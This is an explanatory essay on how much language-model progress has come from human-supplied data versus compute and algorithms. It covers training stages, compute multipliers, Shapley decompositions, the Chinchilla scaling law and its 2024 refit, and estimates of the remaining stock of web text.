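# How Much of AI Progress Has Depended on Data Supplied by People

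## What counts as human-supplied data, and what would its share of progress mean?

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that together compute the likely continuation of a piece of text. Developers train the network on a great many examples instead of programming its abilities by hand. After each batch of examples, an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names three inputs that drive progress at the frontier: computing power, algorithms and data. All three have grown fast at the same time. People made most of the early data by writing web pages and code, and later they were paid to answer questions and judge answers. Researchers disagree about how much of the progress came from this human contribution, partly because they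 define it differently.

Human-supplied data means training material that people made, whether or not they knew it would be used for training. A forum post from 2011 counts, although its writer had never heard of language models, and so does a spreadsheet exercise that an AI company paid an accountant to design.

### What people supply at each stage

Training starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text one token at a time. A token is the unit of text a model processes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. For this stage, people supply ordinary writing and code, nearly all of it produced for purposes other than training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the same range for Claude Opus 5.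 That is the highest range on the form both companies filled in, and neither summary states how many of the tokens came from people and how many from other models.

Actual figures for a training pipeline have to come from an open model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every dataset behind a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They gathered a pool of over 9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles, and pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion. They then ran a shorter phase, called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens aimed at skills such as mathematics and coding. About 57 billion of those came from sources the team labels synthetic, meaning generated by a model or program. People were still part of the process. For one synthetic dataset, the team took 7,500 problems from an existing mathematics collection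 and generated 100 similar ones from each. Whether the result counts as human-supplied depends on how far back one traces it.

Post-training teaches the pretrained model to follow instructions. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates demonstrations, each pairing a request with a good answer. Many pipelines then use preference labels, which are judgements by a person or another model that one output is better than another. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 preference pairs. Only 7,132 of the demonstrations come from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote. Another 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations in which users wrote the questions and a model wrote the answers. A count of "human examples" would change greatly depending on whether it included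 the WildChat rows.

The newest kind of human contribution is tasks with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry, define the RL environment where this happens as the actions open to the model plus the surroundings that determine their effects. Each task adds a prompt and a grader. For example, the model might edit code in a software repository to fix a known bug, and the grader runs the tests. Or it might build a table in a replica of a spreadsheet program, and the grader checks that the table matches a reference solution. Engineers build the environments, and people with domain knowledge write the tasks, which typically cost 200 to 2,000 dollars each.

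Unlike web pages, these tasks lose their use as models improve, so people or programs have to write harder ones. Common training methods compare good attempts with bad ones, so a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. One of the people Barber and Denain consulted suggested discarding a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time.

Robots need a different kind of record. Bengio and colleagues describe models that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into motor commands. Text contains very little about which motor command should follow which image. To supply that information, a person usually steers the robot's arms through a task, such as folding a towel, while a computer logs the images and joint positions. Each recording requires a person and a robot for as long as the task takes.

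### Measuring progress in compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A standard approximation, which *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) takes from earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues, is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Each token costs about six operations per parameter. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and its main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens, so by this formula the run took about $10^{24}$ operations. Data already sits inside the measure of compute: a model of fixed size that reads twice as much text has also used twice the compute.

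Researchers then express an improvement as a compute multiplier, which is how many times less training compute it needs to reach the same performance. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave an example in January 2025 in which a multiplier of 2 lets a developer get a 40% score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the multiplier more exactly. If the old method reaches some performance with compute $C$, the new method reaches it with $C/f(C)$, where $f(C)$ is the multiplier. It is written as a function of $C$ because it can change with scale. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, for instance, changes to the architecture gave multipliers that rose with the size of the training run, up to 1.55 at $10^{20}$ operations.

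The measurement is also somewhat imprecise. *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on how models represent the position of words, estimates the multiplier by calculating how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one. This involves reading a value off a curve drawn through a handful of trained models. When neighbouring models differ in compute by a factor of ten or more, as they do in that paper, drawing straight lines between the points overstates the multiplier.

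Software progress is the fall in training compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, includes both better algorithms and better data in this measure, so it admits that the common name "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer.

Suppose a developer needs $10^{24}$ operations to train a model that answers 60% of the questions on some test. Applying a better filter to the same web pages halves this to $5 \times 10^{23}$, a multiplier of 2. A better optimiser halves it again, to $2.5 \times 10^{23}$. If the two gains multiply cleanly, software progress is fourfold, and a developer who uses $10^{24}$ operations has an "effective compute" of $4 \times 10^{24}$. Half of this "algorithmic" progress, one of the two doublings, comes from better data, although nobody wrote any new text for it.

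### Supply and curation

"Better data" can mean a gain in quantity, quality or coverage, a distinction made in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Quantity means more of the kind of material one already has, such as more encyclopedia articles. Quality means the same skills shown at a higher average level, and Forethought counts removing bad pages as a gain in quality. Coverage means material about knowledge or skills that were missing. Forethought's example is a step-by-step record of an expert building a financial model, where the earlier data held only finished spreadsheets.

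All three can also be divided by whether the improvement came from new human work or from better use of existing work. The second is data curation, which covers extracting, filtering, deduplicating and mixing data.

| | Curation of what exists | New human supply |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Extracting text from scanned papers | More posts, articles and code each year |
| Quality | Filtering; repeating the best pages | Worked solutions by experts |
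| Coverage | Adding an archive that earlier crawls missed | Recordings of office work or robot movements |

Olmo 3 shows how much curation can involve. To choose the proportions of its sources, the team trained many small models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture of topics. They fitted a statistical model to predict test performance from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance. The chosen mixture for web text leaned heavily towards science and software. In trials with models of 1 billion parameters, it lowered the average prediction error across 54 tasks, though results on 13 of them got slightly worse. The team also replaced the usual all-or-nothing filter with a scheme that, in one example, drops the bottom 40% of pages by quality and repeats the top 5% seven times.

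All of that is data progress, and none of it required people to write more. A better filter is research applied to a fixed stock of human writing. The team's collection of academic papers is slightly harder to classify. It was new to open training sets of this kind, and software had to convert the PDFs into plain text, but it also counts as curation, specifically extraction, because scientists had already written the papers.

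The boundary of human-supplied data is blurry in places. Bengio and colleagues point out that curation can take a lot of human labour, in cleaning and labelling. But once a filter works, it can process another trillion tokens with some more computing time, whereas writing another trillion tokens of prose takes people a great many more hours. Expertise is also hard to classify. An accountant's know-how exists before any AI company asks for it, but it becomes training data only when the accountant spends an afternoon demonstrating it, so the demonstration counts here as new supply.

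People also supply some new data as a by-product of other activity. OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and on work in its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings. Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions where users allow it, along with explicit feedback, and its web crawler was still collecting data in July 2026. Nobody commissions this material, so a count of paid data work would exclude it. But a growing share of the recent web is machine-written, so a fresh crawl overstates how much people have added.

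### Three meanings of "share"

There are at least three reasonable ways to work out what share of the invented developer's progress is due to human data, and they give very different results.

One meaning is attribution, which divides the measured gain among its causes. The total multiplier was 4, and the data filter supplied a factor of 2. Because the gains multiply, the natural way to split them is by their logarithms, which gives the filter $\log 2 / \log 4$, or one half. Counting the operations saved gives a different answer. Whichever change came first saved $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations and the later one saved $2.5 \times 10^{23}$, so the filter gets two thirds of the credit if it came first and one third if it came second. Published decompositions all need some rule for dividing the credit. Even if the filter's share is set at one half, that is a share for data, and the share for new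 human supply is zero because the filter worked on the same pages as before.

Removal measures what the developer would lose without the human data. Here the developer would lose the whole result, because there would be no pages to filter and nothing for the optimiser to work on, and the 60% score would drop to the level of guessing. By this measure the human data's share is 100%, but so is the share of compute, since removing all the compute would also destroy the whole result. Shares measured by removal always add up to more than 100% when inputs need each other. The result also depends on whether the developer may replace the deleted data. If text from an older model is allowed, the loss looks far smaller, even though that older model learned to write from people.

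The marginal value is what one more unit would add. Suppose the developer buys 1% more web text of the same kind, and the compute needed for the 60% score falls from $2.50 \times 10^{23}$ to $2.49 \times 10^{23}$ operations. By this measure, human data is worth close to nothing. Choosing a different unit can reverse the result. If the model has never seen bookkeeping, 500 well-made bookkeeping tasks might take it from useless to competent at that job, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the training run. Attribution gives those tasks no credit because they played no part in the past gain.

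The same model therefore yields a share of one half under attribution, everything under removal and almost nothing at the margin, even though the facts are the same in all three cases. People who say that AI owes its abilities to human writers usually have removal in mind, while those who say that more data no longer helps are talking about the margin. Most quantitative studies do attribution, and their results are of little use for predicting what would happen if the supply of human data stopped growing.

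### A stock or a growing supply

That last possibility matters because AI systems may eventually do most AI research themselves. Research could then move much faster, while people would still write, judge and demonstrate at roughly their current pace. Forethought argues that this mismatch is less serious than it looks, since researchers can run a thousand experiments on the same dataset, and software progress by definition means getting the same capability from less. But it also concedes that current methods of raising data quality mostly draw on human skill and human-made artefacts, and that improvement becomes harder once models surpass the best people.

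One can accept that better data drove much of the progress but doubt that people had to supply it, or accept both and doubt that people must keep supplying it. The historical question that bears on the future is therefore which past gains needed a growing human supply and which needed only a stock that already exists. The Olmo 3 filter needed only an existing stock. Tasks that lose their value as models learn to solve them seem to need a growing supply, unless models can write the replacements. Robotics is in the hardest position of the three because it never had a stock of recorded movements comparable to the web to start from.

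## How have researchers divided AI progress among compute, algorithms and data?

Most researchers who have tried to divide AI progress among its inputs wanted to compare the effects of larger training runs and better algorithms. They treated data as one more input that grew along the way. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, made this comparison for programs that recognise what a photograph shows. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, adapted the method to language models released up to 2023. The models in both studies are now several generations old, but later studies still use versions of the method and treat data in the same awkward way.

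Hernandez and Brown had earlier used a more direct method. They found that newer image classifiers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute. Erdil and Besiroglu object that the result depends heavily on the accuracy chosen. An old design can reach a low accuracy with extra compute alone, so better algorithms seem to add little. It may never reach a high accuracy, in which case algorithms seem to explain almost everything. They calculated that the compute required halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and about every three weeks for 88%. They preferred to fit one equation to many models of different sizes and dates.

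### Reading progress off the calendar

Ho and colleagues started with over 400 language models that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. They kept the 231 for which they knew the prediction error, number of parameters, amount of training text and publication date.

They then took a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it reads. They used the form that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law, and let both of its terms shrink with time:

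$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $Y$ the publication date and $Y_0$ a reference year, while $N$ and $D$ again stand for parameters and training tokens. The other letters are constants, chosen to make the equation match the recorded errors as closely as possible. If $a$ and $b$ were zero, a 2023 model would do no better than a 2013 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Positive values mean that newer models have lower error with the same resources, which the researchers interpret as software progress.

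The last step converts the trend into growth in effective compute. In the second term, the passing of time has the same effect as adding text, so "effective data" doubles every $(\beta/b)\ln 2$ years. The same reasoning gives a doubling time for effective parameters. Because training compute is roughly $6ND$, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If effective parameters double once in two years and effective data doubles twice, effective compute doubles three times, or once every eight months.

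The actual estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. The team tried around 90 versions of the equation. The ten that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6.

The trend directly measures only the date. Better architectures and cleaner training text both raise it, and so would a gradual shift towards more favourable ways of running the tests. Developers also tended to adopt new methods while scaling up, which makes it hard to separate the effects of new methods and scale with any such equation.

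### Dividing the credit

Both studies use a Shapley decomposition to calculate each input's share of progress. This method, from cooperative game theory, averages the effect of adding an input over every possible order of adding the inputs.

Suppose an old model scores 40% on a test and a new one scores 80%, after developers increased the compute and improved the algorithms. The new compute with the old algorithms would have scored 60%, and the new algorithms with the old compute 50%. If we count compute first, it accounts for 20 points of the gain and the algorithms for the other 20. If we count the algorithms first, they account for 10 points and compute for 30. Averaged over the two orders, compute accounts for 25 of the 40 points, or 62.5%, and the algorithms for 37.5%. With three inputs, the average covers six orders. The method appeals largely because the shares always add up to the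 whole gain.

The researchers take the middle scores, 60% and 50%, from the fitted equation because nobody trained a 2012 design with the compute of 2022. Any error in the equation therefore leads to errors in the shares.

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this to ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Epoch AI, where both of them worked, rounds their result to about 45% from more compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data. The individual comparisons vary a good deal:

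| From one image classifier to another | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

This study measures data as the number of training images. AlexNet and ResNet50 were trained on the same number, so the study attributes none of the difference between them to data, even if the images were necessary to both. The equation also doesn't account for who labelled the images or how well.

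For language models, compute accounted for a larger share of progress. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the gains to scaling and 5% to 40% to algorithms, depending on which two models they compare. A cruder calculation gives a similar result. If the compute requirement halved about every eight months from 2014 to 2023, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute supplied slightly under two thirds of the combined growth. The team warns that the 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, because they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain.

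These headline shares conceal what happened to data. From a recurrent network of 2012 to GPT-3, the full decomposition runs as follows:

| Source of the improvement | Share | Counted under |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters | 48.6% | Compute |
| More training text | 32.4% | Compute |
| Better use of parameters | 2.1% | Algorithms |
| "Data efficiency" | 16.8% | Algorithms |

"Compute" includes growth in the amount of text, which accounts for nearly a third of the total, because processing each extra token requires more operations. Most of "algorithms" is "data efficiency", which combines better text with better methods of learning from any text. The team acknowledges that its equation cannot separate the two.

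The contribution of data could therefore be read as 17%, 32% or 49% from the same comparison, but none of these figures measures the contribution of human-supplied data. The 32% reflects training on more text, regardless of who wrote it or when. The 17% would rise in the same way whether a company paid experts to write new textbooks or filtered old web pages better.

Even the small share attributed to parameters is uncertain. Anson Ho, the first author, later wrote in a review for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the efficiency gain from data to parameters. The estimate of the overall rate of progress changed less.

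### Later estimates

Predicting the text of Wikipedia articles is a narrow test of what a language model can do, and the best models reach top scores on most harder tests within only a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by combining 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one capability score per model. Their equation predicts a test result from the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. Researchers can then compare two models that were never given the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests.

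To find the rate of software progress, they relate a model's capability $C_m$ to its training compute $F_m$:

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

The slope $k$ is the gain in capability from more compute when everything else stays the same, and $b$ is the quality of the training recipe, meaning algorithms and data together. The estimate of $k$, an average of 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained several sizes of model in each generation with the same recipe, so differences in capability within a generation should come from compute. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

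That figure depends heavily on the slope. Using the slope from Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, using the one from Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The team had no good explanation for the difference. They also left out distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, because the compute of the final training run understates what went into them.

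Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether some companies have better methods than others. They analyzed how 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They modeled each score using training compute, the period of release and the developer, and attributed the remainder to the individual model.

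Their Shapley decomposition divides the variation between models rather than the gain from one model to the next. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for about 32% of the variation and the developer for about 14%, while 47% is specific to single models. Among the best models, compute explains 80% to 90% of performance. In the full set, differences in fine-tuning and specialisation probably separate many models that used similar amounts of compute. But the best model at the end of the period used about 5,000 times more compute than the best one at the start.

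The growth in compute between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 predicts a larger improvement than occurred. GPT-4.5 did worse than its size would suggest. Progress common to all developers cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.5 over the period, which is substantial but small next to 5,000.

This result relies partly on outside estimates of compute for large proprietary models, although compute still dominates at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues leave those models out. Their analysis also excludes reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering, so it leaves out much of the recent progress.

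All four studies put data in more than one place:

| Study | More data counts as | Better data counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Data (number of images) | Algorithms |
| Ho and colleagues, language models to 2023 | Compute | Algorithms |
| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone* | Compute | Training recipe |
| Mertens and colleagues | Compute | Shared progress, developer or single model |

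The gains in the last row are spread across the most categories. If every developer starts using a better public dataset, the gain counts as shared progress. If one company buys an exclusive set of expert solutions, or trains on the outputs of its own strong model, the gain counts as that company's "secret sauce". A finding that compute explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance is therefore not evidence that data explains at most 20%, because the compute share already includes the effect of training on more text.

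Anson Ho reviewed these and similar estimates of the speed of software progress, which range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Unlike most of the published figures, his guess is meant to include post-training.

The review describes a possible source of error in the 2024 equation, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good software on any given date. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and could bias the result in either direction, with the true growth rate perhaps as much as nine times slower than estimated. For example, if the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, a statistical fit can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Ho responds with a simpler comparison that does not need the equation. The open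 model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro. The difference implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year.

### Gains that grow with scale

DeepSeek-V3's design is not radically different from that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. If efficiency improved tenfold a year over that period, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but it is hard to list enough inventions to explain a gain that large.

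Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to build such a list by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small, 3.6-million-parameter version of the modern Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, a method called ablation, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. The components they tested were the activation function, the encoding of word positions, normalisation, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser.

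Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, SwiGLU, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and rotary position encoding cut it by 1.44. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. The gains also did not multiply. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the changes gives a factor of about 3.5, but when the team reverted all four at once, the difference was only 1.33. Testing changes one by one therefore exaggerates what each contributed. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T.

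Together, the measured changes since the LSTM, the recurrent network that preceded the Transformer, came to less than a factor of ten. Adding generous estimates from other papers for better datasets, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, raised the total to about 76. The 2024 study's figure of 22,000 is roughly 290 times larger.

To find the missing gains, the team compared how LSTMs and Transformers scale. They trained both at a range of small sizes and fitted a curve to each. The Transformer's error fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage over the LSTM increased with the size of the run. According to the review for Epoch AI, the advantage was 6.3-fold at $10^{15}$ operations and 26-fold at $3 \times 10^{16}$.

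Extending the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the level they take for 2023, gives this account:

- The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352.
- Changing the balance between parameters and training text, from an early rule by Kaplan and colleagues to the Chinchilla rule, contributes 3.7.
- All the changes whose benefit stays the same at every scale contribute 2.6.

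The product is about 3,360. Measured in logarithms, the first two items, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. The 2024 study used a single multiplier of about 7 for the Transformer and attributed only about 20% of algorithmic progress to it.

If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions in the time trend was the growing benefit of two inventions as developers bought more compute. The measured rate of progress then depends on the baseline used for comparison. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them is the same factor of two at every size.

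The extrapolation is very long, however, because the LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ operations and the curves have to hold over another five orders of magnitude. When the team varied the difference between the two slopes by 25%, while keeping the results at $10^{16}$ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes remained dominant across that range, so their dominance is a more reliable finding than the total of 3,360.

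This account also counts a gain that depended on data as algorithmic. The shift to the Chinchilla rule consists of training smaller models on more text, so a developer without that text could not have achieved the gain. The 3,360 figure excludes gains from better text. The team ran no experiments on datasets because a model's prediction error depends on which text it has to predict, which makes it a poor measure for comparing datasets. The smaller total of 76 includes a factor of 3 for data, taken from a published comparison of web datasets.

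Better data might explain the remaining factor of about 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000, as might better tokenisers, many small inventions or an error in the slopes. Anson Ho gives data a larger role, and thinks it may account for most software progress. One reason is that models had kept improving in the year before he wrote, although training compute had not grown much. Scale-dependent inventions do not explain that well, since they help only when training runs get larger. In the Epoch AI review, he also cites Beren Millidge's evidence that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and that they spend billions on data. Distillation can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. But some studies that tried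 to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, and Ho is not convinced that either better data or scale-dependent inventions can account for the numbers.

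## How much did language models gain from reading more text?

The amount of text is the easiest part of the data contribution to count. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on about 11 billion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 in 2025 on 36 trillion, more than 3,000 times as many. Both figures come from a table by Epoch AI, as do the others here:

| Model | Released | Tokens of training text |
|---|---|---|
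| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 11 billion |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 370 billion |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion |

Epoch AI puts the growth at 3.7 times a year, which is also the average rate between the first and last rows of the table. Much of that growth comes from the jump between GPT-2 and GPT-3. From GPT-3 onwards, the average is nearer 2.5 times a year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a forecast later updated with models up to 2024, estimates 2.4 times a year from a trend through about 80 language models.

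A dataset's size counts each distinct item once, however often it comes up in training (Our World in Data, 2026), so it can differ from the amount of text a model reads. GPT-3 read about 300 billion tokens during training.

Some frontier developers have stopped publishing how many tokens they train on, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Google for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's table gives 4.9 trillion tokens for GPT-4, whereas Villalobos and colleagues calculate about 13 trillion from its estimated compute and a standard ratio of text to parameters. The summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 give only a lower bound, "more than 10 trillion". Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but its table doesn't separate estimates from published counts, so Qwen3 is a safer end point.

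Villalobos and colleagues think that text on the public web grows by between 0% and 10% a year, which is far too slow to explain the 3,000-fold growth in training text over those six years. Nearly all of that growth must therefore have come from developers using more of the text that already existed, or from text that models generated.

### What the extra text is worth

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured how prediction improves with more text. At DeepMind, they trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the Chinchilla law to the results. Ho and colleagues later adapted this equation, which takes its name from the model that DeepMind built to test it:

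$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, the prediction error that training reduces. If a model gives the actual next token a probability $p$, its error on that token is $-\ln p$, and the loss is the average over many tokens. The three terms are:

- $E$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue.
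- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the additional error from having only $N$ parameters.
- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the additional error from training for a limited number of steps on a sample of only $D$ tokens.

The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. With 300 billion tokens, the data term is $410.7 / (3 \times 10^{11})^{0.28}$, or about 0.25. It falls to 0.16 with 1.4 trillion tokens and 0.08 with 15 trillion. Returns diminish steadily because each doubling of the text removes about 18% of what is left of the data term. Halving the term takes about 12 times as much text.

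These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart in the paper, by reading the position and colour of each dot in the PDF. The published equation fitted these points badly. Part of the problem was rounding: the fitted value of $\beta$ was 0.2849, and shortening it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit gives $E = 1.82$, $B = 2085$ and $\beta = 0.366$, and the data term comes out much smaller:

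| Training text | Published constants | Published, with unrounded $\beta$ | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 1.4 trillion | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.075 |
| 15 trillion | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The refit mostly moves error from the data term to $E$. At 300 billion tokens, its data term is 0.12 lower than the published one and its $E$ is 0.12 higher. On this fit, some of the error that looked like a shortage of text comes from the unpredictability of language, and no amount of training text would remove it.

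Increasing the training text 50-fold, from 300 billion to 15 trillion tokens, lowers the loss by 0.17 with the published constants and by 0.10 with the refit. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises by about 18% or 11%, respectively. Even small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability, as the test of Chinchilla below shows.

For GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the refit puts the parameter term of the loss at 0.06 and the data term at 0.13. About 70% of its avoidable error therefore came from too little training text. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, the parameter term is larger, at 0.08 against 0.03 for data. Even an infinite supply of the same kind of text would lower that model's loss by only 0.03. More text would have helped a model of fixed size a great deal in 2020 but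 would help rather little now, which is one reason people can disagree about its value while agreeing on the facts.

The calculation for 15 trillion tokens is an extrapolation, since the largest training run used to fit the equation had 500 billion. The equation's constants are also specific to one collection of text and one architecture. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a later study by Bi and colleagues, which found that the best balance between parameters and tokens depends on the quality of the text.

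### Why more text needs more compute

Because training compute is roughly $6ND$, a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the text has to halve the number of parameters. Here is the refitted law applied to three ways of spending roughly the compute that DeepMind had used on Gopher, its largest language model in 2021:

| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
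| 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.157 |
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 0.182 | 0.032 | 0.214 |

The first row is Gopher, the second is Chinchilla, and the third is a hypothetical model. The hypothetical model has by far the most text but the worst result, because it is too small to make good use of that text.

Before 2022 most developers trained models that were too large on too little text. They followed an earlier rule by Kaplan and colleagues, under which a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, Gopher and several others were each trained on around 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. Their model, Chinchilla, used about 20 tokens per parameter, which became the usual rule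 of thumb. The constants they published imply about 70 tokens per parameter, but the refit agrees with 20.

Chinchilla was trained to test this rule. It used the same compute as Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%, and 65.1% on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, against Gopher's 54.4%. According to the refit, the two models' losses should differ by less than 0.03.

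This is about as close as the literature comes to a controlled experiment on the quantity of text at that scale, though the team also changed the optimiser and adjusted the mixture of sources. They warn that four times as much training text may also have included more of the test material. The text came from the same collection that DeepMind had assembled for Gopher, so nobody had to write anything new to produce the improvement.

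Under the Chinchilla rule, the best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would call for 2.2 times as much text each year. The amount of text has actually grown a little faster, about 2.5 times a year since GPT-3, probably because developers have deliberately used more than the rule recommends.

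The rule minimises the loss for a given training budget but leaves out what happens after training, a limitation that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A company that serves a model to millions of users pays for every word the model generates, and that cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Training a small model for far longer than the rule recommends, which researchers call overtraining, can therefore be cheaper overall. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that Llama 3 70B had about ten times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters, and Llama 3 8B close to a hundred times.

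According to the refitted law, training a smaller model on more text than the 20-to-1 rule suggests reduces quality only slightly. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. By the 20-to-1 rule, the best use of that compute would be a model with about 230 billion parameters trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. The larger model's loss would be only about 0.01 lower, and it would need more than three times the compute for every word it produced. Part of the rise in token counts therefore made models easier to run rather than more capable, so the counts overstate how much ability came from reading more text.

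### How much human text is left

If training text grows 2.4-fold a year while the web grows by a few percent, developers will eventually run out of new text. Villalobos and colleagues tried to estimate when that would happen.

Google's index holds an estimated 250 billion pages, though the number could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Combining the ranges for these figures gives a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens in the index, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

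Much of this text is junk or duplication. Based on experiments with filtered web data, the estimate assumes that developers could use between 10% and 40% of the deduplicated text without losing much performance. It also allows for repetition to increase the supply by up to five times, because a model can train on good text more than once. The result is an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

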